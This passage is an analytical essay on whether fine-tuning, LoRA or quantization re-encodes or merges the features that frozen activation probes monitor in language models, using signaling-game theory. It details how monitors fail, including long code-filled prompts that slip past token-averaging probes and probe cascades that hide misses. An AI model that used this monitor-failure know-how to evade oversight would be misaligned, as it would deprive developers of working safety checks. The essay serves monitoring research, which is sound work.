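# Whether Language Models Re-encode the Features That Safety Probes Read

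## What a safety probe reads inside a language model

A safety probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a score for a safety-relevant property, such as whether a request seeks help with a weapon or whether the model is about to deceive its user. Developers use probes as monitors, and a high score can block an answer or send the conversation to a slower, more careful check. Developers keep training and compressing a model after its release, and each update can change the activations, but they may not refit the probe. Whether the old probe still works depends on how the activations changed.

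### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In the standard design, the transformer, each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. The numbers at any intermediate point are called the model's activations.

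Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds something to it. Leaving aside some steps that rescale the vectors along the way, layer ℓ computes

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

where h_(ℓ−1) is the vector that arrives from the layer below, a_ℓ is what the attention sublayer adds, and m_ℓ is what the MLP adds after it. The vector at any layer is therefore a running sum of all the contributions so far, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) puts it, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), which credits the idea to Elhage and colleagues in 2021, describes it as a shared channel that the sublayers read from and write to. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into scores for the next token. Layer 20 can thus use something that layer 6 added, provided nothing in between cancelled it.

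The layers add features, among other things. A feature here means a property that the activations carry, such as "this request is harmful". The usual working assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction, so harmful requests produce vectors that extend further along some direction v than harmless ones do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes features from components. A component, such as a single neuron, is a place where computation happens. A feature is a hypothesis about a variable that the model uses, and one coordinate of the vector may take part in several features. This distinction matters for monitoring because the architecture keeps layer 12 in place through an update but doesn't fix the direction of a feature.

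### Fitting a probe and measuring it

To fit a probe, developers collect texts with labels, some with the property and some without. In 2025 Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons. The developers run each text through the model and save the activations at one layer or more. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a study from Google DeepMind, took theirs from a layer in the middle of the model. A linear probe then computes

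score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so it measures how far h extends in the direction of w. Developers choose w and b by converting the score into a probability between 0 and 1, penalizing confident wrong answers, and adjusting w and b step by step to lower the penalty. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

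Suppose a toy model represents each request as a vector of two numbers, with h = (0, 1) for harmless requests and h = (2, 1) for harmful ones. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −1 scores the harmless requests −1 and the harmful ones +1. Only the first coordinate differs between the two kinds of request, and the probe has learned to use only that coordinate.

A text has one vector for every token, so the probe also needs a rule for turning these vectors into one score. The simplest rule averages over all tokens. For long prompts, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues scored each token, computed a moving average of the scores, and took its highest value. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, read only the last token of the prompt.

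Developers set a threshold and flag everything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users, so the choice reflects how much weight developers give each kind of error. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs to minimize a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare.

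AUROC, the most common measure of a probe, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC can hide poor performance at low false-positive rates (the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests flagged). Suppose 1% of harmless requests score higher than every harmful request, and the rest score lower. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold that keeps the false-positive rate under 1% will catch no harmful requests. A service with a million harmless requests a day would have to accept 10,000 false alarms a day to catch any. Researchers therefore also report recall, the share of harmful cases caught, at a fixed false-positive rate. Duan records it at 1% and 5%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead computed a version of AUROC that gives more weight to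 low false-positive rates, between 0.1% and 10%.

AUROC also can't show whether an update has shifted the scores relative to the probe's threshold, because it depends only on their order. If an update raised every score in the toy example by 3, the AUROC would stay the same, but a probe with its threshold at 0 would flag every request.

### Probes in use

Probes are attractive because they add little computation. The model already computes its activations, so a probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic study, gives an example with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. A probe that reads all of them needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a pass through a separate model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

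Their system, built to guard the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses a linear probe to score every exchange. It sends only exchanges that score above a threshold to a classifier that needs more compute, then averages the two scores. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic has kept this design for Claude Fable 5.1, where, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), a probe screens all traffic for cybersecurity content and escalates what it flags to a second model. At Google DeepMind, the findings of Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that now guard public versions of Gemini. These systems all defend against misuse by users, but OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists activation probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring of its own models.

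In an arrangement like Anthropic's, the damage from a stale probe would be easy to miss. If the probe scores a harmful exchange too low, the second classifier never receives it, so even a very good classifier can't catch it.

### The writer, the native reader and the probe

For a given feature and layer, the writer is the earlier part of the model that put the feature into the residual stream. A native reader is a later part of the same model that uses the feature, such as the later layers that begin a refusal when a request is harmful. The probe is an outside classifier that reads the same activation vector.

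Language models use separate weights for reading and writing. For a group of neurons in an MLP, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses the input weights to compute the direction in the residual stream that most activates the group, and the output weights to compute the direction the group writes to. Training can therefore change what an MLP writes without changing what it reads. Each MLP reads from earlier layers and writes for later ones, so "writer" and "native reader" are roles with respect to a feature, not fixed regions of the network.

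The native reader and the probe look alike on paper, as both may do little more than take a product with h. Their situations in training are very different. Ordinary training grades the text that the model produces. If the writer starts to express harmfulness in a new direction and the native reader does not follow, the model refuses the wrong requests, the grade drops, and training pushes one or the other back into line. No such correction reaches the probe. Developers fit it afterwards, no part of the model takes its score as an input, and the model would produce the same text if they deleted it. (They can put the probe's score into the training objective on purpose, which changes the situation altogether.)

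Fitting a probe finds a direction that separates the labelled examples, but it may not be a direction that a native reader, or any other part of the model, uses. *Causal Tongue-Tie* describes a gap of this kind, in which language models can encode the direction of cause and effect in their activations while their yes/no answers fail to express it. A good AUROC therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the model's behavior depends on it. Where behavior does not depend on a feature, nothing in training keeps the feature's encoding fixed.

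### What an update does to the model

"Update" covers several different operations. Fine-tuning continues training on a chosen set of examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, and may alter every weight in the model. Reinforcement learning has the model generate its own answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. It doesn't specify how the model should produce those answers, so any internal change that raises the score can result.

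Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction (the size Duan used) has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Developers can keep the correction as a separate adapter or merge it into W.

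Even a low-rank change can disturb a probe. If a matrix W maps the unit vector u to v, adding the rank-one matrix (v′ − v)uᵀ makes it map u to v′ instead, without changing the output for any input perpendicular to u. Another rank-one change can make a later matrix respond to v′ as it used to respond to v. A rank-16 adapter therefore has more than enough rank to change both a feature's direction and the later matrix that reads it. Whether training makes such a pair of changes is an empirical question.

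Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory and time. Unlike fine-tuning, it is meant to leave the model's outputs unchanged, though it introduces rounding errors. QLoRA combines quantization and fine-tuning by training an adapter on top of a quantized model. Duan tested five forms of quantization, three LoRA adapters (both separate and merged), and one QLoRA adapter, but no reinforcement learning. In these tests, probes lost far more accuracy after fine-tuning than after quantization alone, and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) confirms this pattern.

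### Four reasons why a frozen probe can fail

A frozen probe is one that developers trained on the old model's activations and keep unchanged after they update the model. It then scores the new model's activations at the same layer. If its accuracy falls, at least four things could have happened, and they call for different responses.

The update may have re-encoded the feature. In the toy model, harmless requests might now produce (1, 0) and harmful ones (1, 2). The frozen probe scores both at 0, so it can no longer tell them apart. The information has moved to the second coordinate, and a refit probe, trained on the updated model, recovers it completely with w = (0, 1). Suppose the model also has a native reader that used to start a refusal whenever the first coordinate exceeded 1. If it still checks the first coordinate, the model stops refusing harmful requests, and anyone who tests the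 model will notice. If it has switched to the second coordinate, the model refuses exactly what it refused before, and from the outside only the probe seems to have broken. This matched change in writer and native reader is co-adaptation.

Or the update may have merged the feature with something else. For example, harmful requests and harmless questions on delicate subjects might have produced different vectors before the update, but both now produce (2, 1). The frozen probe flags both, and no probe refitted at that point in the model can separate them. A native reader that relies on this vector can't distinguish them either. The model's behavior can still look the same if it already treated both kinds of request alike.

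A third possibility is that the behavior itself changed. For example, fine-tuning might teach a model to answer questions it used to decline. A probe that predicts whether the model is about to refuse would then correctly give those questions lower scores. This would count as an error against the old labels, but only because they are out of date; the model still encodes refusal the same way.

Finally, the inputs may have changed while the model did not. Kramár and colleagues tested a linear probe that averages over tokens, and it missed about 14% of short cyberattack prompts. On the same model, it missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts full of computer code, because a few suspicious tokens hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands. Using the peak of a moving average instead cut the misses to under 2%, but raised false alarms on harmless long prompts from 0.5% to more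 than 13%.

Only re-encoding and merging are failures of the code, and only re-encoding can be co-adaptation. Scoring the same test prompts before and after the update, as Duan did, rules out a change in the inputs. Comparing the model's answers shows whether its behavior has shifted on the prompts tested. A successful refit probe shows that the distinction survived and locates the feature's new code, but it doesn't establish co-adaptation, because it doesn't show that the native reader has learned to use that code. A failed refit is weaker evidence of a merger, because the feature may persist at another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

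The remaining problem is to find when continued training can re-encode a monitored feature, or merge it with another, without a visible change in the model's behavior. This problem can be modeled as a sender and a receiver who can revise their code together while a third party keeps using the old one. The theory of signaling games has tools for analyzing the sender and the receiver.

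## Signaling games and how far a network resembles one

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signaling games in *Convention* (1969) to answer a puzzle about language. Words seem to get their meanings by convention, and conventions seem to require agreement. But people need a language to reach an agreement, so the first language can't have started with one. W. V. Quine and others doubted that any account of such conventions could escape this circle. Lewis replied that two parties can settle on a code and keep to it without discussing it. The layers of a language model are in a similar position. No one specifies which direction in the residual stream stands for a harmful request, yet after training the later layers can use what the earlier layers write.

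### Lewis's game

Planer and Godfrey-Smith's *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* uses one of Lewis's examples, the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston can see whether the British army is coming by land or by sea, but can't organize the defense. Paul Revere can, but he sees only the church tower. The sexton hangs one lantern for land and two for sea, and Revere prepares accordingly.

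In this game, the states are land and sea, and chance decides between them. The lanterns are the signals, and Revere's possible acts are defending the roads and defending the shore. Both players get a payoff of 1 if the act fits the state and 0 if it doesn't. The signal affects the payoff only by influencing which act Revere chooses.

A sender rule s assigns a signal to each state, and a receiver rule r assigns an act to each signal. If state j has probability p_j, the expected payoff is

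u(s, r) = Σ_j p_j · c(j, r(s(j)))

where c is 1 if the act r(s(j)) is the right one for state j, and 0 otherwise. With two states, two signals and two acts, each player has four possible rules. If the British are equally likely to come either way, the payoffs are:

| Sexton's rule | one: roads, two: shore | one: shore, two: roads | always roads | always shore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| land: one, sea: two | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
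| land: two, sea: one | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| always one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| always two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the sexton always hangs one lantern, for example, he tells Revere nothing, and whatever Revere does will be right half the time. Only two pairs of rules score 1, meaning that Revere does the right thing in every state. Lewis called such a pair a signaling system.

The meaning of a signal is conventional in the sense that the payoffs don't favor one signaling system over another. Let π be any relabeling of the signals, such as swapping one lantern and two. If the sender uses the rule s′(j) = π(s(j)) and the receiver undoes the relabeling before responding, so that r′(m) = r(π⁻¹(m)), then r′(s′(j)) = r(s(j)) for every state j and the payoff is unchanged. A game with n states and n signals therefore has n! signaling systems, which is 2 for the lanterns and more than three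 million for ten states.

A signaling system is also stable, because either player does worse by changing a rule alone. If the sexton changes the signal for one state, Revere responds with the wrong act, and both players lose that state's share of the payoff, p_j. They lose just as much if Revere changes the response to one signal. A pair of rules is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing alone, and a strict one if whoever changes alone does worse. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, shows that the strict equilibria of these games are exactly the signaling systems. In any other pair, at least one player can change a rule without loss. If the sender uses one signal for two states, some other signal goes unused, and the receiver can change the response to it without affecting the payoff. If the receiver never chooses some act, the payoff in the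 matching state is 0 whatever the sender does, so the sender can change the signal for that state without loss. If both rules are one-to-one but don't match, the sender can gain by correcting the signal for one of the states that now get the wrong act.

Relabeling the signals gives another code that works equally well, but the equilibrium is strict, so if only one player switches to the new code, the pair's payoff falls from 1 to 0.

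### How a code forms without an agreement

Lewis argued that a code is stable because the players are rational and have common knowledge of the game, meaning that each knows the game, knows that the other knows it, and so on. He explained how a code arises by salience, which is when one of the possible codes stands out. For example, a traveler who wants to warn others about quicksand might plant a scarecrow in it, sunk to the chest. The philosopher Brian Skyrms objected in 1996 that this leaves the common knowledge unexplained, and that sometimes no code stands out. Huttegger adds that the scarecrow works only for people who already see it as representing a person. Lewis's explanation would not work for a neural network, because its layers have no knowledge of each other to reason from.

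Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection and simple learning. Huttegger's version has a large population in which each individual carries a sender rule and a receiver rule and plays each role half the time. Two states give 16 types of individual, and three states give 729. Under the replicator dynamics, the standard model of selection, the share x_i of type i changes at the rate

dx_i/dt = x_i (π_i − π̄)

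where π_i is now the type's average payoff and π̄ is the average for the whole population. Types that do better than average spread. The equation can also describe people who imitate whoever is doing well, so it doesn't have to be about births and deaths.

A population with just two types shows how this creates a convention. Let a share x use "one if by land" both as senders and as receivers, while the rest use the reverse code. An individual scores 1 with those who share its code and 0 with the others, so the two types average x and 1 − x, and the equation becomes

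dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

This is positive when x is above one half and negative when x is below one half. A code used by 51% of the population therefore takes over, even though it is no better than its rival. When nearly everyone already uses one code, the few users of the other disappear.

Huttegger proves that with all 16 types and two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to one of the two signaling systems (the exceptions have measure zero). This is not guaranteed if one state is more likely than the other, or if there are three or more states. Some populations then end up with signals that don't distinguish all the states.

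Two individuals can also arrive at a code by trial and error. In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues gave the sender an urn for each state, holding one ball for signal A and one for signal B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with one ball for each act. Each player draws a ball from the urn for the state or signal they see, does what it indicates, and puts it back. If they win, each adds another ball of the same kind to that urn, and if they lose, they change nothing.

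At first the sender and receiver win half the time. Suppose they win the first round with state 2, signal A and act 2. When state 2 next comes up, the sender will choose A with probability 2/3, and the receiver will answer A with act 2 with probability 2/3. Their chance of success in state 2 is now 11/18, or about 61%. In state 1 it has fallen to 5/12, because the sender still chooses A half the time and the receiver now tends to answer A with act 2. Their overall chance is 37/72, barely above one half, but such small advantages accumulate. Argiento and colleagues prove that the share of wins approaches 1 with probability 1, and that each of the two codes emerges half the time.

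*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2018) extends the analysis to any number of states and signals. The expected payoff still rises on average and converges, but the players may settle on an imperfect code. The paper also points out that the players need not know they are communicating, since each only has to remember which choices were rewarded.

### The analogy with a network

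At a layer that a probe reads, the game's state is the value of a feature, such as whether the request is harmful. The sender is the writer, the signal is the activation vector, and the receiver is the native reader. The act is whatever the native reader adds toward the output, such as the beginning of a refusal, and the payoff is the negative of the training loss.

The analogy between a network and a signaling game requires four premises. First, the writer and the native reader share one payoff. Second, an update changes both the writer and the reader. Third, the code is arbitrary, so another would work equally well. Fourth, the probe is a third party that developers fitted by observing the code, and its success adds nothing to either player's payoff.

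If all this held exactly, an update could in principle replace one signaling system with another without changing the model's behavior. A frozen probe would then be like a British spy who had learned "one if by land" by watching the tower. If the sexton and Revere both switched to the reverse code, their payoff would stay at 1, but the spy would start misreading every signal.

### One loss for the whole model

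The shared payoff is the safest of these assumptions. Ordinary training computes a single loss from the model's output, and no layer has a loss of its own. Animals and people, by contrast, often have conflicting interests. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe a computer search through hundreds of thousands of games with three states, in which the degree of common interest strongly predicted whether informative signaling could last. Godfrey-Smith (2012) observes in *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms* that conflict is less of a problem inside an organism. It should be even less of a problem inside a network.

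But the loss is an average over all the training data, and the part that depends on any one feature may be tiny. A player who breaks the code for state j loses p_j. Huttegger's definition of the game requires every p_j to be above zero, but an update may not meet that requirement. If developers fine-tune a model on 10,000 customer-service conversations, ten of which contain harmful requests, then p is 0.001 for the harmful state. If none do, p is zero, so the loss no longer depends on what the model writes for harmful requests, and the code for them can change as a side effect of other learning. The writer and native reader still share a payoff in that case, but it no longer makes their code strict.

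### Changing both sides at once

For each trainable weight, training computes how the loss would change if only that weight moved slightly. Together, these values form the gradient. Training then moves all the weights at once, so each step combines small changes that would each reduce the loss on their own, rather than making a coordinated switch to a new code.

The gradient carries far more information than the urn players get, since they learn only whether they won. The gradient for the writer's weights passes backward through the native reader, so it reflects how the native reader currently responds to small changes in the signal. The native reader's gradient in turn depends on what the writer currently produces. Planer and Godfrey-Smith regard such mutual shaping as the core of communication and list evolution, reinforcement learning, imitation and rational choice as processes that can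 produce it. Gradient descent plausibly belongs on that list, but the theorems about replicators and urns don't automatically apply to it because they concern different rules of change.

The writer and the native reader can co-adapt only if an update changes both. If developers train only the layers above the probe's layer, the probe reads the same activations for a given text as before, so its output on that text can't change. If they train only the layers below, the native reader is fixed, and the writer can't move a feature out of the direction that the native reader uses without making the model's behavior somewhat worse.

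Activations also differ from lanterns in that they vary continuously, so the writer can turn a feature's direction slightly, say by five degrees. If the native reader takes the dot product of the activation vector with fixed weights along the old direction, its response to the feature falls by only 0.4%, since the cosine of five degrees is about 0.996. A slight adjustment to the reader's weights makes up for that. Many such steps might change the code a great deal without communication ever breaking down, whereas in the payoff table, moving from one signaling system to the other requires either a simultaneous switch or a temporary loss. This seems to me the most serious mismatch between the game and the network, and it makes re-encoding easier than the game suggests.

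### How arbitrary the code is

Swapping the lanterns has a counterpart in the network. Let R be a rotation or reflection of the residual stream, so that RᵀR is the identity. We can replace every matrix W_out that writes to the stream with R·W_out, and every matrix W_in that reads from it with W_in·Rᵀ. The stream now carries Rh instead of h, but each reader computes W_in·Rᵀ·R·h = W_in·h, as before. (The steps that rescale the vectors need further adjustment.) *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out this freedom. A frozen probe does not get the Rᵀ correction, so it computes w · Rh instead of w · h. The earlier toy example, in which the two coordinates changed places, is a relabeling of this kind.

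In trained models, some coordinates of the residual stream are special, although in theory none should be. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, ruled out layer normalization (one of the rescaling steps) and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes, and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Adam scales the step for each weight according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. It does this separately along each coordinate, so the result depends on where the axes lie.

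Such a bias affects which code training finds, but it doesn't make the other codes work worse. Similarly, if the urns in the urn game start with unequal contents, one code becomes more likely than the other, but the players still end up with one of the two.

In fine-tuning, the model's history matters more for an update than the choice of axes. The update starts from a model that already has a code, much as a newcomer joins a population in which 99% of people use "one if by land". Although the code was originally arbitrary, the newcomer has a reason to use the one most people use.

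Relations between features restrict the alternatives further. Planer and Godfrey-Smith distinguish signs that stand alone from organized signs, whose relations to each other affect how they are used. Their example is an alarm call that gets louder as the predator gets closer. If listeners respond to loudness, swapping the calls for two distances would break the pattern. They expect organization to be especially useful inside an organism, where signs are used for computation as well as transmission. An animal that stores the age of each food cache as the strength of a neural connection can find the more recent of two caches by comparing strengths. With unrelated signs, it would need a separate answer for every pair. If a language model similarly relies on the position of "harmful" relative to "illegal" or "violent", then rotating the whole stream preserves these relations, but moving "harmful"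 alone does not.

Lewis's sexton signals only to Revere, but in a network several later layers can read what an earlier layer writes. If five later layers read a feature from the same direction and the earlier layer starts writing it in a new one, performance still suffers if only four of them adapt.

### The probe as a third party

Biologists distinguish signals from cues. A cue is a sign that nobody sends, such as a dark cloud from which an observer predicts rain. By Godfrey-Smith's criterion, neither the use of a cue nor the consequences of that use affect the process that produces it. The same activation vector is therefore a signal for the native reader and a cue for the probe, because ordinary training does not use the probe's score.

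The spy can also fail without any change of code. Suppose the sexton happens to wear a hat on the nights with two lanterns, and the spy has learned to look for the hat. The sexton can leave it at home without telling Revere, who will respond to the lanterns as before. A probe may likewise rely on parts of the activation vector that no native reader uses, and an update can alter those parts without changing the network's behavior. So if a frozen probe fails while behavior stays the same, that isn't evidence of co-adaptation by itself.

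Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, describe the difference precisely by separating a signal's informational content from its functional content. Informational content is the list of probabilities of the states given the signal, provided the signal changes at least one of them. It depends only on how common the states are and on the sender's rule. Functional content depends on what keeps the signal in use. It exists only at an equilibrium maintained by some selection process, and it measures how much each state contributes to keeping the sender's and receiver's rules in place. Shea and colleagues calculate it by comparing the payoffs that follow a signal with the average payoff when the receiver ignores signals and does the best it can.

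For the lanterns the baseline is 1/2. One lantern appears only when the British come by land, and the payoff is then 1, so both kinds of content point entirely to land. If Revere reverses his responses while the sexton keeps the same code, every act is wrong and the functional content disappears, but the informational content is unchanged and the spy does as well as before. The two kinds of content can also differ when signaling works. A vervet monkey's alarm call may be a false alarm most of the time and still have "snake" as its functional content, if the call is worth heeding because of the times when there is a snake.

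A probe's AUROC reflects only the information a code carries, but training protects a code because of its function in the network. A probe is therefore safer if it reads the part of the vector that the network's own components depend on, even if another part separates the test examples slightly better.

The probe can influence training even if developers keep its score out of the training objective. They can test the frozen probe on each candidate update and reject the updates on which it fails. No gradient passes through the probe, but every accepted update keeps a code that the probe can read.

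### When parts of one system count as sender and receiver

The sexton and Revere are two people, but a network's layers are parts of one system, and philosophers have asked when such parts count as sender and receiver. Planer and Godfrey-Smith require that the sender's rule and the receiver's rule each partly explain the other. Being upstream or downstream of an internal state is not enough. They treat meeting this requirement as a matter of degree, and warn that people are too quick to see signs and tend to describe marginal cases in terms that fit only clear ones.

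Godfrey-Smith traces the difficulty within organisms to entangled sender and receiver roles. On the mainstream view of memory in the brain, experience leaves traces that alter later behavior, but no separate step reads them. A transformer's sublayers do have separate weights for reading and writing, which makes it a clearer case. Its roles are still thoroughly mixed in other ways, because an MLP that receives a feature also sends to the layers above it, and those layers receive its contribution added to all the earlier ones.

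The philosopher Rosa Cao applied a more demanding test to the brain in 2012. According to *Evolving Enactivism*, Cao considered single cells and assemblies of neurons as possible receivers, and concluded that only whole organisms show both flexibility and the competence to act. A single MLP would do badly on this test, because it can't refuse a request and only adds a vector that later layers may use or cancel. The later layers together do produce the answer, but if they count as the receiver, the term comes close to meaning everything downstream. The choice of units is also open. *Signaling in the Brain* (2022) discusses whether neurons are the right units or whether synapses or non-neuronal cells would fit better, and in a language model one could equally well choose neurons, sublayers or blocks of layers.

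The weaker standard is enough for monitoring. The argument about frozen probes requires only that training shaped the writer partly through the native reader's use of the feature, and the native reader partly through what the writer supplied. The layer doesn't have to understand anything, and its activations don't have to have meaning in Cao's richer sense. The gradient produces this mutual shaping wherever a feature affects the loss through later layers. But researchers still have to find out which later parts of the network use each feature, for example by altering the feature and seeing what changes.

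### What the game predicts

Taken literally, Lewis's game predicts that a frozen probe will keep working after an update, as long as the probe reads the part of the code that the native reader uses and the update's data still exercise the feature. A signaling system is a strict equilibrium, which is a reason to expect the current code to stay, and in the replicator model a population that has reached such a system returns to it after a small disturbance. Relabeling shows that other codes would work, but it doesn't follow that training will switch to one of them and make probes stale.

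If the codes of real networks move, it must be because the networks differ from the game, and these differences suggest which features move more easily. A feature should move more easily if the update's data rarely involve it, or if only one native reader depends on it. It should move less easily if the update doesn't change the native reader's weights. Experiments can check these predictions about relative risk. We can also infer from the game that if a particular update moved the direction a behavior depended on and the behavior is still intact, something downstream must have changed to match or taken over that direction's role.

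The game doesn't predict how fast a code will change. The urn theorem describes what happens as the number of rounds goes to infinity, while a fine-tuning run may last a few thousand steps and starts from a code that already works. The game also doesn't predict where a feature will go. The spy who ends up always wrong is only an illustration, since nothing in the theory suggests that training tends to reverse a feature's direction.

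Merging, by contrast, doesn't require continuous signals or crowded streams. Even in Lewis's own game, a sender and a receiver can settle on a code that uses one signal for several states.

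## Pooling: when a signal stops carrying a distinction

A sender pools two states by sending the same signal in both. The equivalent in a language model is merging, where two kinds of request produce the same activation vector. A spy who watches the tower for a few more nights can learn a new lantern code, but not a distinction that the sexton no longer signals.

### Complete and partial pooling

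Pooling is complete if the signal doesn't depend on the state, as when the sexton always hangs one lantern. It is partial if the signals separate some states but not others.

Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, gives an example of partial pooling with three equally likely states, three signals and three acts. The sender uses signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2. In state 3 the sender uses signal 2 with probability x and signal 3 otherwise. The receiver answers signals 2 and 3 with act 3, and answers signal 1 with act 1 with probability y and with act 2 otherwise. The receiver is therefore right with probability y in state 1, 1 − y in state 2 and 1 in state 3, which makes the average payoff

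[y + (1 − y) + 1] / 3 = 2/3

whatever x and y are. Complete pooling would give 1/3 and a signaling system 1. The players have enough signals for a perfect code, but they use two of them for state 3 and leave only one for the other two states.

In 1996 Skyrms called the evolution of signaling systems a moral certainty, but he withdraws the claim in this later work. In Kevin Zollman's simulations of the replicator dynamics, 4.7% of runs ended in partial pooling and the rest in a signaling system.

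### Why pooling lasts, and how mutation undoes it

The players could repair the code if the sender used signal 2 for state 2 and the receiver answered it with act 2, but either change alone lowers the payoff. If only the sender changes, the receiver answers signal 2 with act 3, and the pair loses its previous successes in state 2, which were worth (1 − y)/3. If only the receiver changes, the pair fails in state 3 whenever the sender uses signal 2 there, which reduces the payoff by x/3. When x and y are both one half, the payoff falls from 2/3 to 1/2 in either case.

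Pawlowitsch (2006), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*, shows that this outcome is neutrally stable. An equilibrium is neutrally stable if no other pair of sender and receiver rules earns more together than the current pair, counting only sender rules that do as well as the current one against the current receiver and receiver rules that do as well as the current one against the current sender. In the example, with x and y strictly between 0 and 1, the rules that meet these conditions differ only in x and y. None of them separates states 1 and 2, so the payoff stays at 2/3.

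The code's redundancy protects it. Suppose the sender always used signal 3 for state 3, and the receiver always answered signal 1 with act 1. Signal 2 would then be unused, and the receiver would never choose act 2. The receiver could start answering signal 2 with act 2, and the sender could start sending it in state 2. Neither change would lower their score, and with both changes they would score 1. Pawlowitsch proves that no equilibrium with both an unused signal and an act that is never chosen is neutrally stable.

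A little mutation has a similar effect. In the replicator-mutator dynamics, most offspring copy their parent's rule, but a small share adopt a rule at random. In Skyrms's simulations of the three-state game with mutation rates of 1% and 0.1%, every run ended close to a signaling system. Hofbauer and Huttegger (2015), in *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games*, analyze the resting points that mutation leaves near the pooling equilibria and prove that the ones they found are unstable. They couldn't rule out others, but they conjecture that there are none.

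A feedback in their equations explains the instability. Suppose senders begin to use signal 2 for state 3 slightly more often than signal 3. Because signal 3 is now rarer, wrong answers to it reduce fitness less, and selection removes fewer of the mutants who give them. Signal 3 then indicates state 3 less reliably, so senders use signal 2 even more. If senders and receivers mutate at similar rates, the same feedback affects the receivers' choice between acts 1 and 2. As the imbalance grows, one signal and one act fall almost out of use, and the repair can then happen with little loss of fitness.

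### Rare states

These results assume equally likely states. If one state occurs 90% of the time, a receiver who ignores the signal and always chooses the act for that state is right that often. Skyrms imagines a population of such receivers facing senders who ignore the state, half of whom always send signal 1 and half signal 2. A new receiver who responds to the signals will be right only half the time, because the signals carry no information. If the states were equally likely, the other receivers would also be right half the time, so the new receiver would lose nothing by responding.

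Mutation solves this problem only if the states' probabilities are not too unequal. Hofbauer and Huttegger calculated in earlier work that, when senders and receivers mutate at the same small rate, complete pooling becomes stable once the probability of the common state exceeds a threshold between 0.78 and 0.79. If receivers mutate twice as often as senders, complete pooling is never stable.

Well over 99% of real requests are harmless, which is far beyond that threshold, but the frequency that matters is the one in the training data, where developers can make half the examples harmful. An update also starts from a signaling code that already works, and such a code is stable at any nonzero state probabilities if mutation is weak enough. But the rarer a state is, the less mutation its signal can withstand. If the harmful state makes up 0.1% of an update's data, even slight noise in training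 might outweigh the pressure to keep the distinction.

A rare distinction can still matter if the stakes are high. Skyrms points out that predators may be rare, but ignoring them is a bad idea. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, L the loss from complying with one, and 1 the loss from refusing a harmless request. Without a signal, the receiver can always comply, for an average loss of pL, or always refuse, for an average loss of 1 − p. Knowing which requests are harmful therefore reduces the average loss by the smaller of pL and 1 − p. With p = 0.001, the reduction is 0.001 if L is 1 and 0.1 if L is 100.

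In a language model, L is the penalty that the training objective assigns, not the real-world damage from a wrong answer. In standard fine-tuning on example answers, the penalty is larger when the model gives the correct token a lower probability, and the same formula applies to questions about nerve agents and questions about cooking. The severity of a harm helps preserve the corresponding feature only if developers build it into training, for instance by giving those examples more weight.

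### Conflicting interests

Players may also pool because they want different things. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed this case in 1982. Veller and Hayward (2018), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, use a small version with three equally likely states, θ = 0, 1 or 2. The receiver chooses a number r and wants it to equal θ, while the sender wants it to be higher than θ by an amount γ:

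sender's payoff = −(r − θ − γ)²

receiver's payoff = −(r − θ)²

Suppose γ is 0.6 and the receiver believes every signal. In state 0, the sender wants r to be 0.6. An honest signal leads to r = 0 and a loss of 0.36 for the sender, while the signal for state 1 leads to r = 1 and a loss of only 0.16. The sender therefore exaggerates, so the full code is not an equilibrium.

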